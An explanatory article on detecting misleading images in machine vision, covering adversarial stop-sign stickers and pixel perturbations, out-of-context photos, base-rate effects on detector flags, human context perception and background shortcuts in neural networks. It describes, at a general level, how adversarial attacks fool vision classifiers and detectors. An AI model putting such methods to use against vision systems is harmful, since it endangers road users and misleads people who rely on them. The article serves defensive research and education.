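# Using context and metadata to detect misleading or manipulated images in machine vision

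## What misleading inputs, context and metadata are

A machine vision system takes in an image and outputs a judgement about it, such as which objects it contains and where they are. Some images lead the system, or the person relying on it, to a false conclusion. One way to catch them is to compare the suspect object or picture with the rest of the scene, the moments before and after, the time and place recorded in the file, and what others have published about the same picture.

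The usual example is a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real one, and a neural network for road signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. To a person, the stickers look like ordinary graffiti. A person can also use the rest of the street to identify the sign. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out that a stop sign tends to stand near a stop line, a zebra crossing and a street nameplate, and that a speed limit sign would look out of place there. The network could not use this context because Eykholt and colleagues followed the standard method of cropping the sign out of the picture and resizing the crop before classifying it.

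A classifier gives one label to a whole image. An object detector draws labelled boxes around the objects in an image, so it has to process the full scene. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each one; others, such as YOLO, do both in one stage and run faster. The difference between classifiers and detectors matters for the stop sign attack. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that both YOLO and Faster R-CNN found the altered signs about as well as clean ones, though Eykholt and colleagues then extended their attack to YOLO. Commercial cars have also been harder to fool than laboratory models, so the stop sign attack illustrates the problem well but is a poor estimate of the danger on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*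 (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published sign-hiding attacks on four car models. They found no effect in 28 of their 30 test combinations, although an attack worked every time against certain functions.

### Four kinds of misleading input

An input can mislead through its pixels, the physical scene it shows or the text that accompanies it. Sorting inputs by which part is false is useful because a check can rely only on the parts that are still true.

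**Altered pixels.** An attacker with access to the digital image changes its pixel values slightly. Suppose a classifier f gives an image x its correct label y. The attacker looks for an image x′ close to x, by some measure of distance, for which f(x′) is not y, or is a particular wrong label the attacker has chosen. Such an x′ is called an adversarial example, and people often cannot tell it from the original. The scene existed, the camera recorded it properly, and the date and place are right. Only the pixel values are false, usually just those over the object under attack, although the attacker can change pixels elsewhere in the image too.

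**Altered physical objects.** The photograph accurately records what was in front of the lens, but the object's appearance is misleading, so a signed record of the photograph would still be valid. The attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and despite a printer's colour errors. Eykholt and colleagues used optimisation to find a small pattern that pushed the network towards "Speed Limit 45" on average over many views of a road sign. They confined the pattern to a graffiti-shaped area on the sign's face and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. They could not control the background, which changes with the camera's position.

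This group also includes attacks that use light instead of stickers, such as a projected image of a sign. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) cites an attack that uses shadows. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a borderline case, a dotted sticker on the camera itself, which leaves every object in the scene untouched. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, an attack on an object detector aims to make it put an object in the wrong category, miss an object that is there, or detect one that is not.

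**Edited or generated pictures.** These pictures show a scene that is partly or wholly false. An edited photograph may still be accurate outside the edit. A fully generated picture isn't evidence of any scene, and the only facts it can provide are about the file, such as where it first appeared. Such pictures are more often meant to deceive people than machines. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, argue that whether to call a picture synthetic depends on the question, because an edit can change the answer to one question about the picture, such as what a person is holding, without affecting another, such as who the person is.

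The European Digital Media Observatory (2026) found that a record 16% of fact-checking articles (252 of 1,605) dealt with content made or manipulated with AI. However, AI involvement can be hard to prove. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 fact checks and articles from the British organisation Full Fact that raised the possibility of AI involvement. Full Fact concluded unequivocally that AI was involved in only 33 of them, and used "almost certainly" or a close equivalent in another 13.

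**Genuine photographs with false claims.** An out-of-context image can be an unaltered photograph, and any surviving metadata can be accurate, but the claim that accompanies it is false. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of fact checks, lists what such a claim can get wrong: the date, the location, the identity of a person or object, and the circumstances, as when somebody presents a celebration as a riot. One of its examples is a photograph of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore with the claim that it shows a hotel in Kenya. Forensic analysis of the pixels doesn't help, because there is typically no manipulation to find.

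This was the most common form of image manipulation among the fact checks that Dufour and colleagues studied, through the end of their data in November 2023. Whether it still is depends on which posts are counted and how they are sorted. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, collected 26,979 posts with images, from January 2021 to January 2026, to which users of X had attached corrective notes. They sorted the posts with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Human experts judged 79.3% of a sample of its labels correct. The largest group, over 7,000 posts, used images to give a slanted version of the truth, for instance with a caption that exaggerated what the picture showed. Wholly fake images were about as frequent as manipulated ones. Slanted posts are hard for any automatic check to detect because they may not contain a wrong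 date or place.

The four kinds also appear together. In March 2026, Tuquero found that much of the viral imagery of the Iran war was either AI-generated or old footage presented as new (*Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, 2026). A tool that recognises only generated images would miss the old footage.

### Where the cues come from

Context is information beyond the object being judged. Computer vision researchers often use the word more narrowly, to mean which things tend to occur together. In an example from a UC Riverside article, tables tend to appear with chairs, but tigers rarely do. Metadata is data about an image other than its pixels, such as capture time, place, camera and editing history. Cameras record much of this in standard fields known as EXIF, which are unsigned, so anyone with the file can change them.

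Jia and colleagues write a media file as x = (p, r, c), where p is the visible content, r the attached or recoverable records and c the context available to whoever is reviewing it. For practical purposes it helps to divide the cues a little further, by source:

- The same image: other objects, the background, the relative sizes and positions of things.
- Other frames and sensors: the moments before and after, a second camera, a laser scanner.
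- The file's record: EXIF fields, or signed records where they exist.
- The outside world: earlier copies of the picture, maps, weather data, news reports.

The order runs roughly from what a deceiver can change most easily to what is hardest to change, at least for digital images. Someone who can edit one part of a picture can usually edit the rest and rewrite the EXIF fields too, but an archived copy on somebody else's server is harder to alter. When the deceiver tampers with a physical object instead, the surrounding scene is hard to change, since putting stickers on a sign is easier than repainting the junction.

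### Two sources for one fact

The checks all follow the same basic scheme. Each one estimates a fact, such as the type of a sign or the hour a picture was taken, once from the suspect part and once from another source. It then measures how far the two estimates disagree and flags the image if the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

For the stop sign, one estimate is the detector's label and the other comes from the scene. Li and colleagues summarise each region of the image together with its relations to the other regions. For each category of object, they train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. The auto-encoder for speed limit signs was trained only on the surroundings of speed limit signs, so it reproduces the input badly when given a stop sign at a crossing. The size of the error measures the disagreement between the label and the scene.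 Similarly, a photograph's recorded time can be compared with the time estimated from the height of the sun, and a city named in a caption can be compared with the city named in the caption of an earlier copy, if one is found.

Context and metadata can expose a misleading image only if the deceiver has not changed them too. In the UC Riverside article, Amit Roy-Chowdhury, a co-author of *Connecting the Dots*, gives the example of an attacker who swaps a stop sign for a speed limit sign and also removes the crosswalk. If the crosswalk stayed, the car's computer might still work out that it needs to stop. His group built attacks that use a learned graph of which objects occur together to decide which other objects to change. Once a deceiver controls both the content being checked and the context or metadata it is checked against, agreement between them carries no information, however precisely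 the check measures it. An edited picture with matching EXIF fields passes for the same reason.

Two checks can also share a weakness by accident. Jia and colleagues warn that apparently independent signals may fail together when someone runs a picture through a generator again. Even when nobody has tampered with the second source, a disagreement shows only that something is wrong. The caption may be false, or the camera's clock may have been off by an hour.

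### Measuring a check

A threshold produces two kinds of error, each with its own measure. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of misleading inputs that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest inputs that it wrongly flags. DW gives a real-world example of a false positive, in which Grok, the chatbot on X, identified a current photograph from Gaza as an old image from Iraq and so helped to discredit a genuine picture.

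Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the ROC-AUC. This equals the probability that the check scores a random misleading input as more suspicious than a random honest one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The ROC-AUC is convenient because it does not depend on any one threshold, but it can be high for a check that performs poorly at low false positive rates. For example, a check that ranks 5% of honest inputs above every misleading input and the other 95% below has an ROC-AUC of 0.95, yet it catches no misleading inputs at any threshold that keeps the false positive rate under 5%.

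Li and colleagues count false positives per region, and a detector proposes many regions in each image, so the rate per image is higher. If an image has 100 regions and errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% per region would produce a false positive in about one image in ten.

Neither rate answers what someone looking at a flag actually wants to know, which is how likely the image is to be misleading. That depends on how common misleading images were to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

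odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

A flag's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the flag is if the input is misleading than if it is honest, which equals recall divided by the false positive rate. If a check has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, its flags have a likelihood ratio of 90, which is strong evidence by most standards. If 1% of inputs are misleading, a flag raises the odds that an input is misleading from 1:99 to 90:99, slightly worse than even. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 99%, so it lowers the odds that an image is misleading to about a tenth of what they were.

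The same result as a share of flags, with π for the proportion of misleading inputs (the base rate), R for recall and F for the false positive rate, is:

share of flags that are correct = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The top line counts the correct flags, and the bottom line adds the false ones. When π is small, 1 − π is close to 1, and the false flags come from a vastly larger pool. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works this through for 100,000 interactions. At a base rate of 1% there are 1,000 attacks, of which the check stops 900, and it also interrupts 990 honest interactions. At 0.1% it stops 90 attacks and interrupts 999 honest interactions. The detector and its ROC-AUC are unchanged, and the share of correct flags has dropped from 47.6% to 8.3%. The formula gives these values for a recall of 90%:

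| Share of inputs that are misleading | Correct flags at a 1% false positive rate | Correct flags at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

When attacks are rare, cutting the false positive rate helps the person reading the flags far more than raising recall. In the 0.1% row, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift the share of correct flags from 8.3% to about 9%, while cutting false positives tenfold would lift it to 47.4%.

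Published test sets can hide this, because they contain far more fakes than ordinary traffic does. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a deliberately difficult test of deepfake detectors on 100 images, 79% of the images are fake, so a program that labelled every image fake would be 79% accurate. The base rate can also change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. At a base rate of 1%, about 57% of the single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% of the alerts from the ensemble, whose false positive rate is 9.4 times higher.

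The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after an image is flagged. If a human reviews the image, flags can be useful even when most of them are wrong, but that error rate is unacceptable if a flag makes a car brake or leads to a photographer being publicly accused of fakery. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also suggests running a check only at high-value decision points, such as before a large money transfer, because attacks make up a larger share of the traffic there and the same detector's flags are therefore more often right.

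## How human vision uses context

The light that reaches the eye, like a single image given to a machine, is compatible with many scenes. The brain picks one using the surroundings and a lifetime's knowledge of what scenes are usually like. It does this quickly and effortlessly, and is usually right, but the same use of context often causes its mistakes.

### One image, many possible scenes

A patch of grey is the simplest example. The light coming from a surface (its luminance, L) depends on how much light falls on the surface (E) and on the share of that light the surface reflects (its reflectance, R):

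L = E × R

Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, point out that people can observe luminance directly but have to derive illumination and reflectance, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. A luminance of 20 units could come from dark paint that reflects 20% of 100 units of light, or from pale paint that reflects 50% of 40 units, and a viewer can't tell which from the patch alone. Kingdom (2008) describes the same problem for edges. A change in luminance has many possible causes, such as a shadow or a change of material, and the visual system has to find the actual one.

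Bayes' rule applies here as it does to a flag on a suspicious image. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the image if the surface is pale and in shadow, divided by its probability if the surface is dark and in full light. For the patch alone the ratio is 1, because both scenes would produce exactly 20 units, so the patch doesn't change the odds. Only the prior odds and the rest of the image can favor one scene over the other. For example, a soft-edged dark region that runs across several surfaces is much more probable if there is a shadow.

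The same reasoning applies to whole objects. Willems and Peelen (2021), in *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language*, give the example of a distant object that people see as a boat if it is on a lake and as a car if it is on a road. Calling this inference doesn't imply that people reason consciously or that the brain literally multiplies odds.

### The checker shadow

Edward Adelson, a vision scientist at MIT, published the best-known demonstration of how human vision uses context in 1995. It shows a cylinder standing on a checkerboard and casting a shadow across some of the checks. A dark check outside the shadow is labelled A, and a pale check inside the shadow is labelled B. The two are exactly the same grey on the page, but B looks much lighter.

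Whether a viewer's inference from context counts as a mistake depends on the question. In an illustrative picture of a board, patch A is dark paint that reflects 20% of 100 units of light, and patch B is pale paint that reflects 50% of the 40 units that reach it in the shadow. Both send 20 units to the eye. A viewer who takes the shadow into account concludes that A is dark paint and B is pale paint, which correctly describes the board. If the viewer is then asked which patch of the picture is lighter and makes the same inference to answer B, the answer is wrong because the pixels are equal.

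The question of which square is brighter is also easy to misunderstand. Bach remarks in *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion* that viewers sensibly judge the material instead. On the website of the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, Adelson treats the effect as a success of the visual system, which measures light poorly but has the more useful job of working out what the objects in view are like. *The Checker Shadow "Illusion"* (2018), a philosophy paper, argues that the usual presentations, including the one on Adelson's site, misinterpret the effect.

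The MIT explanation lists the cues that reveal the shadow. Check B is surrounded by darker checks, and a check that is lighter than its neighbours is probably lighter than average whatever the lighting. The shadow has a soft edge, while painted checks have sharp ones, and the visual system tends to ignore gradual changes in light. The object casting the shadow is visible. Where four checks meet, their edges form an X, which usually signals a change of paint. Researchers still disagree about how the brain combines such cues. In some theories, it splits the image into a lighting layer and a surface layer, but these theories have trouble explaining certain other illusions, and some researchers think simple comparisons of brightness and contrast are enough.

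All of these cues lie outside check B or at its border. The picture is flat and consists only of grey values, which Adelson arranged to look like a cylinder and a shadow. Someone can therefore change how an object looks to people by altering only its surroundings.

### Objects in the right and wrong scenes

Surroundings also affect which object people think they have seen. In *The effects of contextual scenes on the identification of objects*, Palmer (1975) showed people a drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly showed them a drawing of an object. The object either fit the scene, like a loaf of bread, or was out of place, like a mailbox with a similar shape. People identified objects that fit the scene most accurately, objects shown without a scene less accurately, and out-of-place objects least accurately.

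In 1982, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz broke down what it means for an object to fit. They listed five relations between an object and its setting:

- Support: objects rest on surfaces.
- Interposition: objects hide what is behind them.
- Probability: an object is likely in some scenes and unlikely in others.
- Position: a likely object still has its usual places within the scene.
- Size: an object has a familiar size relative to the things around it.

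*Objects in Context* (Koralus and O'Shea, 2008), a set of seminar slides on the experiment, compares these rules to those of language, where a sentence can be grammatical but meaningless or can break the grammar itself. Participants read the name of an object, saw a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, and then saw a marker at one location. They had to say whether the named object had been there. They were slower and less accurate when the object broke any of the rules except interposition, and breaking several rules generally made their performance worse. They detected normal objects just as well when something else in the drawing was out of place. This suggests that they had understood the scene well and that the difficulty was specific to the object that didn't belong.

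In 2004, Davenport and Potter switched to photographs and asked people to name the object instead of answering yes or no. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, repeated the experiment in Italian with the original pictures. Twelve participants saw each picture for 80 ms, followed by a jumble of scene fragments to cut short further processing, and then typed the name of the object in the foreground. A priest, for example, might appear in a church or on a football field. Five raters who couldn't see the backgrounds marked the answers, and "person" did not count as "priest". The participants named 77.4% of objects correctly in fitting scenes and 56.0% in unfitting ones.

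Similar colour and texture might explain that gap, since the sandcastle matched the beach and the priest's robes matched the walls of the church. Munneke and colleagues therefore made a second set of pictures in grey. They paired objects of similar shape, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp, and showed each object in both a street and a living room. The gap shrank, but people were still correct 63.0% of the time in fitting scenes and 49.7% in unfitting ones. In a third experiment, people saw a hint beforehand about where the object would be, which was right on two trials out of three. Accuracy was still 52.6% in fitting scenes and 46.4% in unfitting ones, and the scene had the same effect whether the hint was right or wrong. So concentrating on the object apparently doesn't stop the background from affecting people's judgement.

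### The guessing objection

Hollingworth and Henderson argued in 1998 that much of the early evidence came from guessing. A participant who recognises a street but misses the object at the marked spot might guess yes when asked if it was a fire hydrant and no when asked if it was a sofa. If each object was really there in its own trial, the participant is scored as right about the hydrant and wrong about the sofa without having seen either. This score measures recall but not the false positive rate, and the same guessing habit would also produce false reports of hydrants in streets that had none.

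Hollingworth and Henderson first repeated the 1982 procedure and found the same advantage for objects that fit the scene. When they changed the procedure to control for guessing, the advantage disappeared. It was also absent when participants had to choose between two object names and the scene gave no hint about which was correct. In one version, participants did better with objects that didn't belong in the scene. If this is right, the scene affects what people report, but they recognize the object without using the scene.

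Researchers addressed the concern about response bias mainly with naming tasks, where a blind guess is much less likely to be right because any word is possible. Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021) argue in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* that response bias cannot explain the naming results. That seems a little too strong, because someone who has made out only a robed figure is still more likely to type "priest" after seeing a church.

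A newer design deals with this better. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, asked people about the state of an object, such as how far open a laptop was, on a 20-step scale. Whether the laptop is in an office or somewhere absurd gives no hint about the angle of its lid, so people can't guess the answer from the scene. In the combined data from 116 people, errors were larger in scenes that didn't fit the object than in a control condition that overlaid two scenes. But the effect was tiny. The type of scene accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in errors, and the main analysis in the first of the three experiments found no significant effect.

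The evidence that unfitting scenes hurt recognition is more consistent than the evidence that fitting scenes help. In Markov and Võ's data, fitting scenes were no better than the control. Lauer and colleagues compared scenes with scrambled textures and found the same pattern: unfitting scenes clearly lowered accuracy, while the benefit of fitting ones was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which used scrambled scenes as the baseline, found both the harm and the benefit. Fitting scenes probably help more when the object is hard to recognize on its own, and add little when it is something like a laptop in plain view.

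### Degraded objects and the brain

In a task with nine categories, Brandman and Peelen (2017) blurred objects until people could identify only 37% of them when shown alone. People identified over 70% of the same blurred objects when the surrounding scene was restored.

The researchers also recorded brain activity with functional MRI (fMRI), which shows where activity occurs by tracking blood flow, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows when it occurs by measuring magnetic fields outside the head. *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context* (Peelen, 2025) describes how they trained a program to tell living from non-living things using brain activity produced by clearly visible objects. They then tested it on activity from degraded objects alone, degraded objects in scenes, and scenes with no object. In the part of the visual cortex that responds to objects, the program did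 considerably better when the degraded object was in its scene. When the scene appeared alone, activity in this region did not help the program tell the two categories apart.

If a road merely led people to guess "car", the empty road should also have produced a car-like pattern. Instead, as Willems and Peelen point out, the object and the scene together carried more information than the sum of what each carried separately. The MEG recordings showed two peaks of information about the object, at 160–180 ms and 280–300 ms after the picture appeared, and the scene increased only the second peak.

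Two explanations of how scenes aid object recognition make different predictions about that late activity. In the parallel account, separate pathways analyse the object and the scene, and a later decision stage combines the results, with nothing passing from the scene pathway to the object pathway. In the feedback account, the scene pathway sends its result back into the object region, where it acts as a prior and resolves the ambiguous shape. The two accounts are hard to distinguish with brain imaging because scene-related activity in the object region might come after recognition, for example if a person who has already worked out that the blob is a car then imagines one.

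Wischnewski and Peelen (2021), in *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition*, tested the feedback account by disrupting each region at a chosen moment. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head delivers magnetic pulses that briefly interfere with the cortex underneath. If a region is doing necessary work at that moment, accuracy should drop. They stimulated three regions, each in a separate group of 24 people:

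- early visual cortex, where visual signals first arrive in the cortex;
- the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects;
- the occipital place area, which responds to scenes.

Each picture appeared for 33 ms and showed either a clear object on a plain grey background or a pixelated object in its normal scene. Participants chose the object's category from eight options. The two tasks were equally hard. Participants correctly categorized 75.8% of the clear objects and 76.7% of the pixelated ones, so the scene made up for the lost detail. On every trial, the researchers gave two pulses 40 ms apart in one of three windows: 60–100, 160–200 or 260–300 ms after the picture appeared. The table shows the windows in which stimulation reduced accuracy compared with other windows.

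| Region | Clear object without a scene | Pixelated object in its scene |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 60–100 ms and 160–200 ms | 60–100 ms |
| Lateral occipital cortex (objects) | 160–200 ms | 260–300 ms, and to a lesser degree 160–200 ms |
| Occipital place area (scenes) | none | 160–200 ms |

The scene region mattered at 160–200 ms, and only when there was a scene to use. About 100 ms later, the object region became necessary again, but only for objects that people had to recognise from context. The feedback account predicts this order, but the parallel account doesn't explain why the object region would be needed again after the scene region has finished.

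The evidence is good but leaves another explanation open. The pixelated objects always appeared in scenes and the clear ones always alone, so the late activity could be extra processing that any degraded object requires, without input from the scene region. Wischnewski and Peelen accept that their experiment can't exclude this by itself. They think it unlikely because in the earlier MEG study the late signal was stronger for degraded objects in scenes than for degraded objects alone. One of their other predictions failed. They had expected feedback to early visual cortex to matter most for objects in scenes, but it mattered for clear objects without scenes. Because they selected participants on whom the stimulation was known to work, the results are more reliable for the timing of the effect than for its size in people generally.

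### Seeing correctly and knowing that one is being fooled

A person who has read the explanation of the checker shadow illusion and measured both greys still sees square B as lighter. They can correctly say that the greys match, but knowing this doesn't change how the picture looks. Many illusions persist in this way.

A different input does change it. *From pixels to surfaces*, a University of New South Wales teaching page, lets the reader cover everything except the two checks, which then look very similar. Viewers can also cut out the checks and lay them side by side, or read the pixel values with image software. Each method removes the context or takes a measurement that the context can't affect, giving the viewer a second estimate of the checks' shades. Without that estimate, the viewer couldn't tell from looking at the picture that something was wrong.

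Movement can also provide a second estimate of depth. A hole painted on a pavement looks deep from one spot and flat from a few steps to the side. But the brain may interpret the new evidence to fit its earlier conclusion. People expect noses to be closer to them than foreheads, and they tend to see the hollow inside of a mask as an ordinary face. The textbook chapter *Seeing* notes that viewers also reinterpret the motion to fit the face they expect.

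People are better at noticing an object in the wrong scene than at noticing an illusion, at least when asked. In Markov and Võ's first experiment, participants rated how well an object suited its scene from 1 to 6, averaging 4.37 for fitting scenes and 2.82 for unfitting ones. They were also slightly more confident about the object in fitting scenes. Electrical recordings from the scalp show a response to the mismatch roughly 300 to 400 ms after the picture appears. Lauer and colleagues found this response even when the background was only a close-up of a material, such as bathroom tiles behind a pinecone. Researchers disagree about whether the earlier part of the response reflects difficulty recognising the object or difficulty making sense of it afterwards.

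Noticing a mismatch is not enough to detect deception, because a genuine photograph may show a priest walking across a football field. Expectations can also stop people from noticing an anomaly. When people search a scene for an object, they look where they expect it to be and for the size they expect, which makes the search far more efficient. However, Willems and Peelen report that people easily miss a target whose size is wrong for the scene.

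### Adversarial images and human choices

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether the small pixel changes in adversarial examples, which people usually dismiss as noise, have any effect on people. An attacker normally needs to know how a network's output responds to each pixel, which nobody can measure in a brain. They relied instead on the fact that an image that fools many networks will often fool another. They optimised each image against ten networks at once, and added a first stage to each network that blurred the image away from the centre, as the eye does.

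The researchers showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 ms, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. The brief display and the patterns made people err sometimes, so that small effects could be detected, and left the brain little time for feedback. In each session people chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. An adversarial cat was a photograph of a cat altered to make networks answer "dog". Each pixel could change by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is visible on a screen but doesn't make a cat look like a dog to someone with time to look.

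Any pattern laid over a photograph might make it harder to recognise. As a control, the researchers therefore took the same pattern, flipped it upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the proper attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. The number of people who did worse on the adversarial images was:

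| Choice | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the flipped pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spider or snake | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three groups, they picked the category the attack targeted more than half the time, which is hard to explain by poor image quality.

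*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of the effect. Its first experiment has the same design and numbers of participants as the 2018 study, so it probably uses the same data. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) for adversarial images than for the flipped control, a medium-sized effect. Part of the difference may be because the pattern covers up useful detail. When 50 other people did the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, they still made more errors on the adversarial images, 13.5% against 8.9%.

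The later experiments in the paper avoid both the short exposure and the strong patterns. People saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In the most convincing of these experiments, the researchers might alter one copy of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. A participant who simply preferred the less distorted copy would choose the same one both times, but participants' choices tended to change with the question. In three similar experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants chose the copy predicted by the networks more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two.

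Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, found that the alterations had a detectable effect on people's choices even when no pixel changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. In cat-or-truck experiments at that strength, people made the predicted choice in 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that had played no part in making the images did so in 85.3%. Participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary and continued to see the original object clearly. The researchers warn that an altered photograph could, for example, make a politician look less trustworthy to a large audience. This danger is so far hypothetical, since their experiments tested categories like cats and trucks.

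Earlier work with cruder images was more contentious. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports experiments in which people could often tell what label a machine would give to an adversarial image, including natural photographs where the attack altered a small area away from the main object. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers, and it fell to near chance when the experimenters controlled for these factors. This criticism applies to any broad claim that people and networks see adversarial images in the same way, but it applies poorly to the 2023 results, where the two copies were nearly identical and people made different choices from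 the same pair when asked different questions.

It is still unclear why people resist these attacks so much better than networks do. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why their images fooled people only when time was short. Feedback and sideways connections in the brain, which the networks they used lacked, may make human vision more robust once they have time to act. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable as networks to attacks designed for human vision, while attacks designed on networks without such connections may not carry over to people. The 2023 experiments show that a slight influence remains with unlimited viewing time, but they don't show which explanation is right.

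## How machine vision models respond to context and to illusions

Neural networks learn to use the scene around an object without being explicitly told to, because the scene helps predict the label in their training pictures and training strengthens whatever patterns of pixels reduce the error. Using the scene often makes networks more accurate, as it does people. But it is hard to tell which patterns a network has learned, and a model that gives the same answer as a person may have reached it in a quite different way.

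### How the surroundings reach the answer

In a convolutional network, each first-layer unit takes its input from a small window of pixels, typically 3 × 3. A second-layer unit takes a 3 × 3 window of first-layer units, so it depends on 5 × 5 pixels, and a third-layer unit depends on 7 × 7. The area of the picture that can affect a unit is called its receptive field. Networks also shrink the image between layers, which makes receptive fields grow much faster. Many classifiers then average the last layer over the whole picture before choosing a label, so almost any pixel can influence the result.

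A vision transformer can combine distant parts of the image from the start. It cuts the image into square patches and uses an operation called attention to update each patch's description with a weighted mix of the descriptions of all the others. In a common design, an extra summary vector collects information from the patches, and the model predicts the label from that vector alone.

Object detectors usually compute features for the whole image before they classify the contents of each box. The features inside a box therefore carry some information about what lies outside it, even though the box fits tightly around the object.

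These designs let a network use the background, and the training data make it useful to do so. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) treats deciding whether a picture contains a certain object as combining two kinds of evidence, one from the region where the object would be and one from the rest of the scene. Suppose that one office photograph in 1,000 contains a train, and that a vague shape in the corner is 100 times as probable if it is a train than if it isn't. The odds of a train are then 100:999, or about one chance in eleven, so "no" is the better guess. If a sharper view raises that factor from 100 to 100,000, the odds become about 100:1 in favour of the train. So a good guesser relies on the scene mostly when the object is hard to make out. Most training and testing also gives no credit for "not sure", which pushes models towards a confident guess.

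The calculation only works if the offices in front of the camera resemble those in the training data. A cue that predicts the label in training but fails elsewhere is called a shortcut. Shortcuts are especially a problem with misleading images because a deceiver can choose an unusual combination on purpose.

### Backgrounds as shortcuts

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. For cows in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal.

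A few photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues built a much larger test using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph wildlife when they detect heat or movement. The background barely changes between pictures from one site, and some species are more common at some sites than others, so a network could learn to associate a particular bush with coyotes. They trained an Inception-v3 classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of the test pictures from those sites and 41.04% of the pictures from nine new sites in the same region.

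Training and testing on pictures cropped to the animal, which removed most of the background, greatly reduced the error rates, to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. Errors still more than doubled at new sites. A crop keeps a little of the background, and a new site also differs in lighting, camera and viewing angle, so the experiment doesn't show that context explains the whole gap.

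*Noise or Signal* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers gave objects new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from random pictures. Both sets of images contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures how much the model depends on a matching background. The researchers found that models could classify pictures from backgrounds alone, and that a background from the wrong class could cause a wrong label.

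Detectors can also miss objects. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), researchers cut objects out of one photograph and pasted them into another. A detector that found several objects in a living room failed to detect a pasted elephant in many of the positions they tried. The elephant was in an improbable place, but its edges and lighting were also wrong, so either or both could have caused the misses.

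### Displaced objects in newer models

These early tests mostly compared a suitable background with an unsuitable one. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, built a graded version. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes with plausible generated background, and pasted in objects from classes increasingly distant from the original.

The distance comes from ten trained image classifiers. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. If u_i and u_j are the lists for classes i and j, the distance between them is:

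D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so D_ij is 0 when they point the same way. Bersch and colleagues rescaled the distances from each classifier and averaged them. They then tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text. Every model's accuracy fell as distance increased, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the nearest and the farthest pairings.

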